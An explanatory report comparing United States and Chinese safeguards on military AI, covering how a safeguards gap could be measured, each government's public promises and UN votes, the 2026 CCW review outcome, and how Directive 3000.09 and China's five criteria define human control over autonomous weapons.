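# Military AI safeguards in the United States and China, and whether a perceived gap speeds up deployment

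## What a safeguards gap is and how it could be measured

Military AI means artificial intelligence used in weapons, in targeting and command support, or in other military work that affects the use of force. The United States and China are its two leading developers, and each government presents itself as responsible and the other as careless. Officials use this charge to justify moving faster, arguing that if the rival fields AI with few checks, their own checks take time they cannot spare.

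Both versions of the charge came up in March 2026. A Shenzhen TV reporter asked China's foreign ministry about American plans to probe Chinese power grids with AI tools. The reporter quoted an unnamed person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking, who called the plans "a response to what's coming out of China and the lack of guardrails". Spokesperson Mao Ning replied by calling the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026). About a week later Jiang Bin, a spokesperson for China's defence ministry, answered a question about reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI. He said that all relevant weapon systems must stay under human control, according to *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), from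 the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

A safeguard is a promise, rule, test, review or technical limit meant to stop a military AI system from failing or people from misusing it. A safeguards gap is a difference between the safeguards two states actually apply. Measuring the gap requires choosing which systems and which safeguards to compare.

### Three kinds of military AI

Weapons with autonomy carry out some part of finding or striking a target without an operator. The Pentagon wants to give more autonomy to swarms of armed drones and to underwater vehicles, SecurityWeek reported. Swarm Forge, one of seven priority projects in the Department of War's January strategy memorandum (2026), has combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, showed uncrewed ground vehicles, drones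 and autonomous jets at a parade in September 2025, according to QOSHE's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026). The parade is decent evidence that this hardware exists, but poor evidence of what it can do without an operator.

Decision-support systems propose targets, assessments or courses of action to a human who decides. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, run by the company Palantir. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office describes it as a platform that fuses sensor data to detect objects in real time. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, citing the trade outlet Breaking Defense, reports that the head of that office said Maven was used in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days. There is much less public information about Chinese systems. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes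 them as "emerging" and reports PLA interest in software that would process large volumes of open-source data for strategic decisions.

General-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT or China's DeepSeek, produce text, code and plans on request. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models, and about two months later it counted more than 1.2 million users, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI* (2026). In China, researchers at Xi'an Technological University used DeepSeek's model to generate military simulations, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025). Military AI as defined above includes a language model that helps to plan a strike, but not the spreadsheets and job descriptions that make up much of the activity on GenAI.mil, because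 these have no bearing on the use of force. Language models can also be hard to separate from decision-support systems. In February 2026 the Pentagon was reportedly getting Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, partly through Palantir, the company behind Maven. The Pentagon has since designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which cut off the company's defence work, according to SecurityWeek.

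### Four layers of safeguard

A public promise is a government's statement to its citizens and other states about what it will or will not do. An internal rule, such as Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, binds the state's own forces. Actual practice is what testers, commanders and crews do, both in routine operations and in combat. A technical limit is built into the system itself. For example, a drone may be unable to arm outside a marked area, regardless of promises or orders.

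A state's safeguards can be strong at one layer and weak at another. For example, two states might own Heron, an invented harbour-defence system with a radar, some cameras and twenty small drones that can pick out an approaching boat and strike it.

| Layer | State A | State B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public promise | A person will approve every strike | None |
| Internal rule | An officer must confirm each target | The same, but secret |
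| Actual practice | In a busy exercise the officer has four seconds per boat and confirms all forty | Crews rehearse every week and reject any boat they cannot identify |
| Technical limit | Drones press on with the attack if the radio link fails | Drones cannot arm more than 3 km out, and abort if the link fails |

State B is ahead of State A on practice and technical limits but behind on promises. Their rules are identical, though nobody outside State B knows that. A diplomat who reads public statements would trust State A, even though a fishing crew would be safer near State B's harbour.

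Published comparisons of the United States and China mostly cover the top half of such a table. Mishra and colleagues note that the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020 (responsibility, equitability, traceability, reliability and governability) and that China has formalised none, although a 2022 Chinese position paper affirms more general aims such as safety and control. This is a real difference in promises and rules, but it is much harder to tell how far it affects practice. The Fudan centre cautions that principles may not fully become verifiable constraints in classified operations, which applies to Chinese principles as well as American ones.

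### The loop, and what testing can show

Writers on autonomous weapons describe the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and striking. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the usual terms to the Pentagon's definitions. With a human *in the loop*, Heron's drones attack only the boats that an operator has picked. This category also includes missiles that steer themselves to a target the operator chose. With a human *on the loop*, Heron picks and attacks boats itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, Heron picks and attacks boats without further human involvement once someone has switched it on.

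These terms suit decision-support software badly. Maven proposes and a person decides, so there is a human in the loop by design, and what matters is how much thought goes into the decision. The reported 13,000 targets in 38 days come to about 340 a day. That figure cannot settle the matter without knowing how many officers shared the work and how long each of them took. The worry itself is reasonable: in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless states define which decisions must remain in human hands. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred word for AI.)

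Test and evaluation is how a military judges, through trials and analysis, whether a system works and is safe enough, both before and after troops receive it. In outline, testers write down what the system must do and in what conditions, run it in simulation and on a range, get people to try to fool it, and count the failures. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's testers must check that an autonomous weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt, and that it finishes its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or request the operator's input. Testers must start again after any change in how the system operates, including changes from machine learning.

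A test record without errors gives only limited assurance. Suppose Heron completes 300 independent trials without striking the wrong boat. By a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 1 per cent, and only for the weather, boats and tricks they tried. Updating the software weakens that conclusion, which is a particular problem for language models because the Department of War wants its users to have the newest ones within 30 days of their public release.

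### The institutions

In the United States, the Pentagon writes the internal rules and runs the tests, while Congress passes the defence budget and can demand information. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, notify Congress of any waiver under it, and report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These reports need not be made public. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, publishes most of its findings, and its audits of the Pentagon's AI work are one of the few public sources on what the Pentagon does in practice.

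In China the Central Military Commission, the Party body that Xi Jinping chairs, commands the PLA and issues its regulations. The foreign ministry speaks for China at the United Nations and in arms-control talks, and the defence ministry answers journalists and deals with foreign militaries. Most of what foreigners hear about Chinese safeguards comes from these two ministries, neither of which commands troops, so it belongs to the layer of public promises. No Chinese body is known to publish anything like a GAO audit of a PLA programme.

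### Actual, visible and perceived gaps

Because the two countries publish such different amounts, this section distinguishes three kinds of gap. The actual gap is the difference in the safeguards that two states apply. The visible gap is the difference that public documents show. The perceived gap is the difference that decision-makers in one state believe exists. In the Heron example, the actual gap mostly favours State B, while the visible gap favours State A. The perceived gap may differ between the two governments. State A's ministers, who have read nothing from State B, may assume that it has no checks at all, and State B's ministers may believe that State A's promise is only for show.

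A state that publishes its rules will often look better than one that does not. A state that publishes its *failures* can look worse, even when it is the safer of the two. The number of failures that outsiders can count is roughly

published failures = actual failures × share that testers catch × share that the government releases.

Suppose one state's system fails 20 times in a year, its testers catch 18 of the failures, and the government discloses all 18. In another state, the same kind of system fails 60 times, the testers catch 15, and the government discloses none. Outsiders see 18 failures in the first state and none in the second, so the more careful state looks reckless. They also can't tell whether the second state's zero reflects a system that rarely fails, testers who rarely look, or censorship.

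Published rules can count against the state that publishes them, because critics can see the exceptions. US Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding, but it allows the deputy secretary of defence to waive that review in case of "urgent military need". Outsiders have no comparable PLA text to object to, whether the PLA has a similar review with a similar exception, a stricter one, or no review at all.

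The perceived gap is also hard to measure because officials who call the other side careless may believe it, find it useful to say, or both. In the Geopolitechs newsletter article *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, a scholar named Jin argues that Washington presents itself as a responsible user of AI partly to shift pressure onto its competitors. Breaking Defense's *To Compete with China on Military AI, U.S. Should Set the Standards* (2025) recommends something similar, arguing that the United States should lead on military AI norms partly to put pressure on Beijing. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, see Chinese diplomacy on AI rules as a bid for advantage too.

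Fear that a rival has weak safeguards is also easy to confuse with fear of its military capabilities. When Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued for more autonomy in drone swarms, SecurityWeek gave the reason as competition with rivals like China that could do the same. That concern is about what China can build, and it would be a reason to hurry even if China's safeguards were excellent.

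### How to rank the evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on the layer it concerns. For promises and rules, the strongest evidence is an *official text*. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Bessent's account is some evidence of what both leaders promised, but a joint text would establish it.

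Official statements about the other side can show that a gap is perceived. The remark about China's "lack of guardrails," for example, is some evidence, though very indirect, that a person close to the Pentagon perceives a gap, but it is not evidence about China's guardrails.

An audit is the best source on actual practice because auditors can compare the rule with the records and question the staff. But it covers only the programmes the auditors chose, on the date they looked, and a public version may leave out classified findings. A test result is the best source on technical limits, provided that the testers disclose the conditions and the number of trials; without those details, a developer's statement that a system passed its tests is just another promise.

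The next method is *expert reading* of a country's military writing, and assessments of China often have to rely mostly on it. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics, and found that many of the writers worried that the PLA lagged behind the US military. These articles, now old, are good evidence of what Chinese specialists argued in print at the time, but weaker evidence of what the PLA did, since the writers may have had budgets to defend.

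*Inference from silence* ranks last. Silence is evidence of weak safeguards only to the extent that a careless state is more likely than a careful one to keep quiet. The Pentagon's autonomy policy has been public since 2012, so its withdrawal would be worrying. The PLA routinely keeps most of its internal rules secret, presumably including good ones, so an outsider can infer very little from the absence of a Chinese text.

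## What each government has promised in public

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a legally binding limit written specifically for military AI. Both are already bound by international humanitarian law, which also applies to strikes planned with AI. Its treaties and customs require armies to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. Any further promises the two governments have made are political, so breaking one would do some damage to a government's reputation but would not be illegal.

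Promises are the only type of safeguard that China publishes about as freely as the United States does, so the visible gap in promises should be close to the actual gap.

### Early common ground

The main forum for talks on autonomous weapons is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and a separate protocol for each type of weapon it covers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. In 2019 China, the United States and 96 other countries agreed there on a set of guidelines, according to Lau's *China, US see the risks AI systems can bring*. Under these non-binding guidelines, humans must remain responsible for using autonomous weapons, developers must comply with humanitarian law, and armies should test the weapons fully before deploying them.

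In December 2021, the United States rejected a binding agreement and proposed a "code of conduct" instead, according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). Less than two weeks later, China submitted a position paper on regulating all military applications of AI, not just weapons. China called on states, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible, to keep relevant weapon systems under human control, to avoid immature technologies that could do serious harm, and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. The paper does not define "relevant" systems or "immature" technologies.

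### The Political Declaration and China's 2023 initiative

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at The Hague in February 2023 and published the final text that November. It told the UN in writing that the Declaration contains ten "foundational measures" for the full range of military AI. Under these measures, armed forces should review AI weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and train operators not to trust a system too much. They should also test each system for well-defined uses throughout its life and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

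The measures are non-binding and drew on existing Pentagon policies, Breaking Defense (2023) reported, so the Declaration required little change from Washington. It was a bigger step for other governments, and more than 50 joined, but China did not.

The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn the Declaration, but it doesn't seem to have done much with it either. In a November 2025 Breaking Defense article, *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, three experts from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, urged the State Department to build on the Declaration. They noted that the administration's AI Action Plan had largely sidestepped norms for military use.

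Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, between the two versions of the American text. The initiative deals mainly with civilian AI, but in it China also asks all countries, especially major ones, to take a prudent and responsible attitude to developing and using military AI.

The American Declaration is more demanding than the Chinese text. A critic could ask whether a particular drone has had a legal review, or whether its crew can switch it off, and a government that had endorsed the Declaration would be embarrassed to answer no. The Chinese text calls for prudence, and it is hard to see what would show that an army had failed to be prudent. Still, each state that endorses the Declaration judges its own compliance, and there are no inspections.

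### Three summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM), and the first took place in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed that summit's short "call to action", in which they acknowledged the risks of military AI and invited each other to write national rules.

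The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more specific text, a "blueprint for action" that calls for appropriate human involvement in the use of military AI and human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States and about 60 other countries endorsed it. China attended but did not endorse it, and does not seem to have published a detailed objection. The nuclear passage is unlikely to be the whole reason, since Xi accepted a similar but narrower sentence two months later.

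By the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the United States had stopped signing too. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, according to Geopolitechs. The head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, nevertheless promised that China would not engage in an AI arms race with other countries and would "maintain policy transparency".

Washington does not seem to have given a formal reason for declining. The fullest explanation of both refusals comes from Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee. This is his own interpretation, not the official position of either government. Jin thinks the United States fears that international rules would slow its technological development and erode its lead, prefers to write rules with allies rather than with China, and wants to keep its options open in sensitive areas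 such as autonomous weapons.

This explanation does not fully fit A Coruña. Jin says the United States refused to sign binding rules, but he also says that both countries saw the declaration as lacking practical binding force. An aversion to binding rules cannot explain why a government turned down a text without any. Nor can it explain why the United States endorsed the two earlier summit texts, when it had the same lead to protect. The change of administration in January 2025 looks like a simpler explanation, although it leaves open what the new administration disliked.

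Jin is more informative about China. He gives some of the usual diplomatic reasons, such as that principles like "responsible use" are vague and that the framework could entrench Western dominance. But he adds that China is catching up fast in military AI and needs to preserve room for its own research, development and deployment. He ascribes a very similar motive to Washington, and a Party newspaper had little to gain by inventing one for China.

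He also names two obstacles the countries share. Military AI is so secret that nobody could verify compliance, so each state fears it would keep its word while the other cheated. The technology also changes faster than diplomats can write rules.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi discussed the risks of military AI in San Francisco in November 2023, but Lau noted that nothing specific came out of it. A year later in Lima, according to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also spoke of developing military AI in a prudent and responsible manner, which is China's standard phrase.

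The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose an AI system misreads satellite data and reports fifty incoming missiles, a second system recommends a response, and a president with six minutes to decide follows the recommendation. A human controlled the decision, so both governments would have kept their promise. The sentence also doesn't apply to software that carries out a launch order, or to AI used in conventional attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces. It doesn't define control or provide a way to check compliance.

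The United States had already promised more than this on its own. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to *informing* and *executing* a president's decision on nuclear use. Those two words would cover the warning system and the launch software in the example. The first version of the Political Declaration contained similar language, but the final version did not. China has made no comparable promise about the systems that inform or carry out the decision.

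No later joint text seems to repeat the 2024 sentence. In November 2025, the CNAS experts suggested that Trump and Xi extend it to other nuclear powers and have officials work out implementation and verification, so that work was evidently still to be done. The agreement that Bessent described after the Shenzhen talks would be broader and might well include nuclear use, but no written statement contains it.

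### China's promises since 2025

China's arms control white paper of November 2025 repeats much of the 2021 position paper, including its calls for prudence and human control of relevant weapon systems and its opposition to absolute military advantage. In October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department, summarized the position in four principles at the UN. Two repeat older promises that humans will keep control of weapons and that states will use the technology responsibly. The other two are "differentiated regulation" and "inclusive consultation". China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reported that Sun also said final responsibility must lie with people.

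"Differentiated regulation" is the most promising of the four, because it implies that China would regulate some military uses of AI more strictly than others. A list of which uses belong in which tier would make it a real commitment. Sun also called for a balance between security regulation and technological development, which China could use to argue against any limit it dislikes.

### Votes at the United Nations

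UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons put governments on record, though they are not binding. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, votes on them each autumn before they go to the full Assembly.

On 29 October 2026 the committee approved a draft calling on CCW members to start negotiating an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, which cites UN documents (*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). The United States voted against, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China abstained, as did Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*.

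The United States voted for the first such resolution in November 2023, which the committee approved by 164 to 5 with 8 abstentions, and for its successor in 2024. But it voted against the November 2025 resolution, when the count was 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions. China abstained in 2023 and 2025.

The American position changed less than the votes suggest, partly because the resolutions became more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, while by 2026 the committee was asking for negotiations. The Biden administration also opposed a treaty. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense in 2023 that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a binding instrument, and the administration feared that a treaty would put the countries that complied with it at a disadvantage. It might therefore also have voted against the 2026 text,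 so it's impossible to tell from the votes alone how much of the switch was due to a new president and how much to a tougher resolution.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

Member states review the CCW every five years, and campaigners had hoped that the November 2026 review conference would open treaty negotiations. A group of government experts had met for 30 days over three years to work on the "elements" of a possible instrument. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt on the last day of meetings, 4 September. The group still adopted its report by consensus that day.

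The elements are the most detailed text on autonomous weapons that both the United States and China have accepted. Under the elements, according to 日本時事新聞, states should operate such weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an attack, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against operators' tendency to trust the machine too much, and responsibility for its use cannot pass to the machine. The elements are not binding and contain no new ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that the experts had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. At a preparatory meeting a week later, Austria's delegate complained that "a few delegations", which the delegate did not name, had brought in far-reaching changes at the last minute, according to an unofficial machine transcript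 on the page for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

At the same meeting, the American delegate praised the elements, asked for a mandate of several years, and proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply humanitarian law to these weapons. In a statement of a few sentences, China called for the conference to hold "consensus-based negotiations" on a mandate acceptable to everyone. China did not say whether the eventual result should be a treaty.

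In a working paper of 4 November, the United States proposed that the experts draft a non-binding instrument, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031. According to Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци*, which relays Newsweek's reporting, the United States argued that states can adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly as technology changes, and that such rules do not create separate legal regimes for countries that ratify a treaty and those that don't. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new prohibitions.

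Both proposed schedules for a treaty would have produced a draft before the first version of the instrument that the United States favoured for its speed. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted a draft protocol in 2027, after 25 days of negotiation. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiation a year and a draft protocol by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The point about speed is still fair, because the treaty would then have needed ratification, which can take years. A draft that the main military powers reject might also change little.

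At the conference, Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union, and the delegates never adopted an agenda. After five days of largely informal talks, they agreed that the experts should "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over 2027 and 2028. Most states wanted "negotiate" instead of "elaborate", and the delegates dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence, according to Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whom Deen (2026) interviewed in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. The experts will meet for ten days a year and must also recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol.

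According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable. Drafting the instrument is a step forward, because the previous mandate asked the experts only for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). But they now have 20 meeting days to draft it, after needing 30 for the elements, and any one state can still block the outcome.

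The United States got less than it wanted, because the mandate is three years shorter than it proposed and does not rule out a treaty. China could accept the outcome without taking a side.

### The commitments and votes together

None of the entries below is legally binding.

| Date | Commitment or vote | Support | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | CCW guidelines on autonomous weapons | Consensus | Accepted | Accepted |
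| Dec 2021 | Chinese position paper on military AI | China's own | – | Author |
| Feb 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | About 60 states | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Oct 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | China's own | – | Author |
| Nov 2023 | Political Declaration, final text | More than 50 states | Author | Did not join |
| Nov 2023 | UN First Committee vote | 164–5–8 | For | Abstained |
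| Sep 2024 | REAIM blueprint, Seoul | About 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Nov 2024 | Human control over nuclear use | The two leaders | Agreed | Agreed |
| Nov 2025 | UN First Committee vote | 156–5–8 | Against | Abstained |
| Nov 2025 | Arms control white paper | China's own | – | Author |
| Feb 2026 | REAIM declaration, A Coruña | 35 of 85 states | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Sep 2026 | CCW experts' elements | Consensus | Accepted | Accepted |
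| Oct 2026 | UN First Committee vote | 163–5–9 | Against | Abstained |
| Nov 2026 | CCW mandate to elaborate an instrument | Consensus | Accepted | Accepted |

### Whether China is the more willing to accept limits

China's stated support for a treaty is the main argument in its favour. Washington regards a treaty as unnecessary, while Beijing says it favours a legally binding instrument "when conditions have matured", according to Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. China has also avoided voting against the UN resolutions, though it could have joined Russia in doing so if it wanted no limits at all.

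China's public statements would forbid very little. For example, an officer might launch a drone swarm that then finds and attacks vehicles by itself. China's position paper requires human control of relevant weapon systems, but China could say that the officer exercised control by choosing the time and place of the launch, or that the swarm isn't a relevant system. In 2018 China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. In 2022 it described which weapons it considers unacceptable, and a ban on those terms would not cover the swarm. The conditions are so strict that few real weapons would meet them. One is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.

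The rule against seeking absolute military advantage is also hard to apply, because no army admits to seeking it. Chinese officials mostly use the phrase when talking about the United States.

De Roucy-Rochegonde calls China's stance a "carefully cultivated ambiguity", according to The Straits Times. Under the consensus rule, China can express support for a treaty without having to sign one, as long as the United States and Russia oppose it. That support may still be sincere. China and the United States have both joined the CCW's 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, so China does sometimes accept a ban on a weapon before armies have used it. But its present position would look the same whether it wanted a treaty or merely expected others to prevent one. If China stated in advance what conditions it would regard as mature for a treaty, it would be easier to tell which is true.

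### Whether the United States is the more responsible

On paper, American commitments are stronger than China's. The Political Declaration is more specific than anything China has proposed, and the American nuclear commitment of 2022 covers more than the sentence the two countries agreed on in 2024. The United States also endorsed every major multilateral text on the subject short of a treaty until the end of 2024.

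Since then the American record has moved the other way. The United States has twice voted with Russia and North Korea against resolutions that more than 150 states supported, and at A Coruña it declined to join a non-binding declaration, the kind of text it says it prefers to treaties. That refusal damages the American claim more than the votes do. A government can vote against a treaty for the reasons Washington gives and still take safeguards seriously, but those reasons don't apply to a declaration that wouldn't have bound it.

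The United States has promised more in public than China, but it has become less willing to promise anything new. China's promises have hardly changed since 2021. American officials would be roughly right to say that China's published promises include no meaningful limits on military AI, and Chinese officials would be right to say that Washington is blocking a treaty. But these public positions don't show that either country's armed forces test their AI systems less than the other's or leave more decisions to them.

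## Human control over weapons in the two countries' definitions

The United States and China both promise to keep humans in control of weapons that use AI, but neither defines control in a way that requires a person to approve each attack. The definitions in the main US text, Directive 3000.09, determine which of the Pentagon's weapons need approval from senior officials. China's main text, a 2022 working paper, is a proposal to other CCW members about which weapons a treaty should ban. No comparable PLA text is public, so PLA officers may work under stricter or looser definitions than the ones Chinese diplomats use.

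### The three American categories

The Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by what the operator decides, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. An *autonomous* weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon does the same, but its operators can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It can still handle tasks such as finding and tracking potential targets, suggesting them to the operator, timing the shot and homing in on the target.

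The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous therefore depends on what counts as a specific group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a model of tank does not. A missile that an officer sends against one column of tanks is semi-autonomous, while a missile that searches a valley for any tank of that model is autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one.

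The same drone can also fall into different categories depending on how a military uses it. The American company Anduril makes Altius drones that can carry out a whole mission by themselves, according to Just Security, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. The directive classifies weapons by their intended use. A weapon counts as autonomous if it is meant to act autonomously in any mode, and commanders need approval before they start using a semi-autonomous weapon autonomously.

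Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before development and from three before fielding. The main exemptions are for operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, crewed vehicles or uncrewed craft, provided they attack equipment and not people. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval.

### What "appropriate" human judgment requires

Designers must build weapons in every category so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". To meet this standard, the armed forces must teach operators what a weapon can and can't do, show them its status clearly, and give them procedures for switching its functions on and off. The people who authorise or operate the weapon must use it with appropriate care and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement.

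American policy does not require a human in the loop, and it does not prohibit weapons that nobody supervises after launch. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment under this policy means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control of it. For example, a commander might confirm that a stretch of coast has no civilian radars, limit a radar-hunting drone to that area for two hours, and launch it. She may have exercised appropriate judgment without ever seeing the radar that the drone destroys.

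The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called it "a flexible term" and said no single level of judgment could suit every context. The standard still has some meaning, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will attack has hardly exercised judgment by launching it. But it sets no minimum that an outsider could use to show that the Pentagon had broken its own rule.

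The exact wording of the revision ordered by the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) therefore matters. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that he was concerned a rapid update could limit operators' ability to exercise human judgment. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

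### China's five criteria

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. It lists five characteristics of the unacceptable kind:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out the task.
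3. Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: the weapon learns from its environment and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

China's proposed ban would cover only weapons with "all of the five characteristics". The text alone leaves a little doubt, because it introduces the list with "include but not limited to". But Acheson reported that when Canada questioned China's paper in July 2022, China insisted that the features must be taken together (*Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, 2022). Gerald Mako of Cambridge University found no change in this position through the 2025 meetings (*Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, Lieber Institute, 2026).

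The indiscriminate-killing criterion makes the ban very narrow. Humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and an army has little use for a weapon that might attack its own troops. The evolution criterion is hard to apply because someone would have to establish what humans had expected the weapon to do. China acknowledged part of this problem by encouraging more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

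According to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, China had already put forward the same five features in 2018 as its definition of lethal autonomous weapons in general. In a 2022 paper, it also described acceptable weapons, which can be highly autonomous but must always be under human control, comply with humanitarian law, and allow people to suspend them "at any time". The suspension condition is more concrete than the American standard, which doesn't rule out weapons that nobody can recall. However, China wants each country to choose its own measures for regulating acceptable weapons, so the 2022 paper doesn't commit the PLA to any particular measure.

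Other Chinese statements add little detail. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for military AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". A month later, China's *Working paper* (2025) endorsed a "people centered" approach but did not mention the five criteria. Neither these texts nor Jiang Bin's March 2026 remarks specify any decision that a person must make, such as choosing the target or authorising the launch. Mako thinks China's position is closer to a human on the loop than to human approval of every target.

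The United States usually uses the term "human judgment", while China tends to use "human control". The CCW elements that the two countries accepted in September 2026 seem to include both terms, judging by the United Nations transcript of the chair's summary.

### A radar-hunting drone under both definitions

A hypothetical armed drone circles over a coastal area for hours, detects radar signals and dives onto the transmitter. No operator chooses the radar, but an operator can recall the drone until just before impact. Israel's Harpy drone could already find and destroy radars by itself in the early 1990s, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the American definition.

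This drone is autonomous under the directive because it picks its own targets from a general class. It is also operator-supervised, as long as its operator can recall it in time to prevent unacceptable damage. It would need both senior approvals, because hunting radars along a coast is not defending a base or ship against an incoming attack.

If the drone instead escorted uncrewed aircraft and attacked only the radars that threatened them, the Pentagon could argue that it fell under the exemption for defending uncrewed craft. A version that only jammed radars could also be exempt, because the directive has a separate exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

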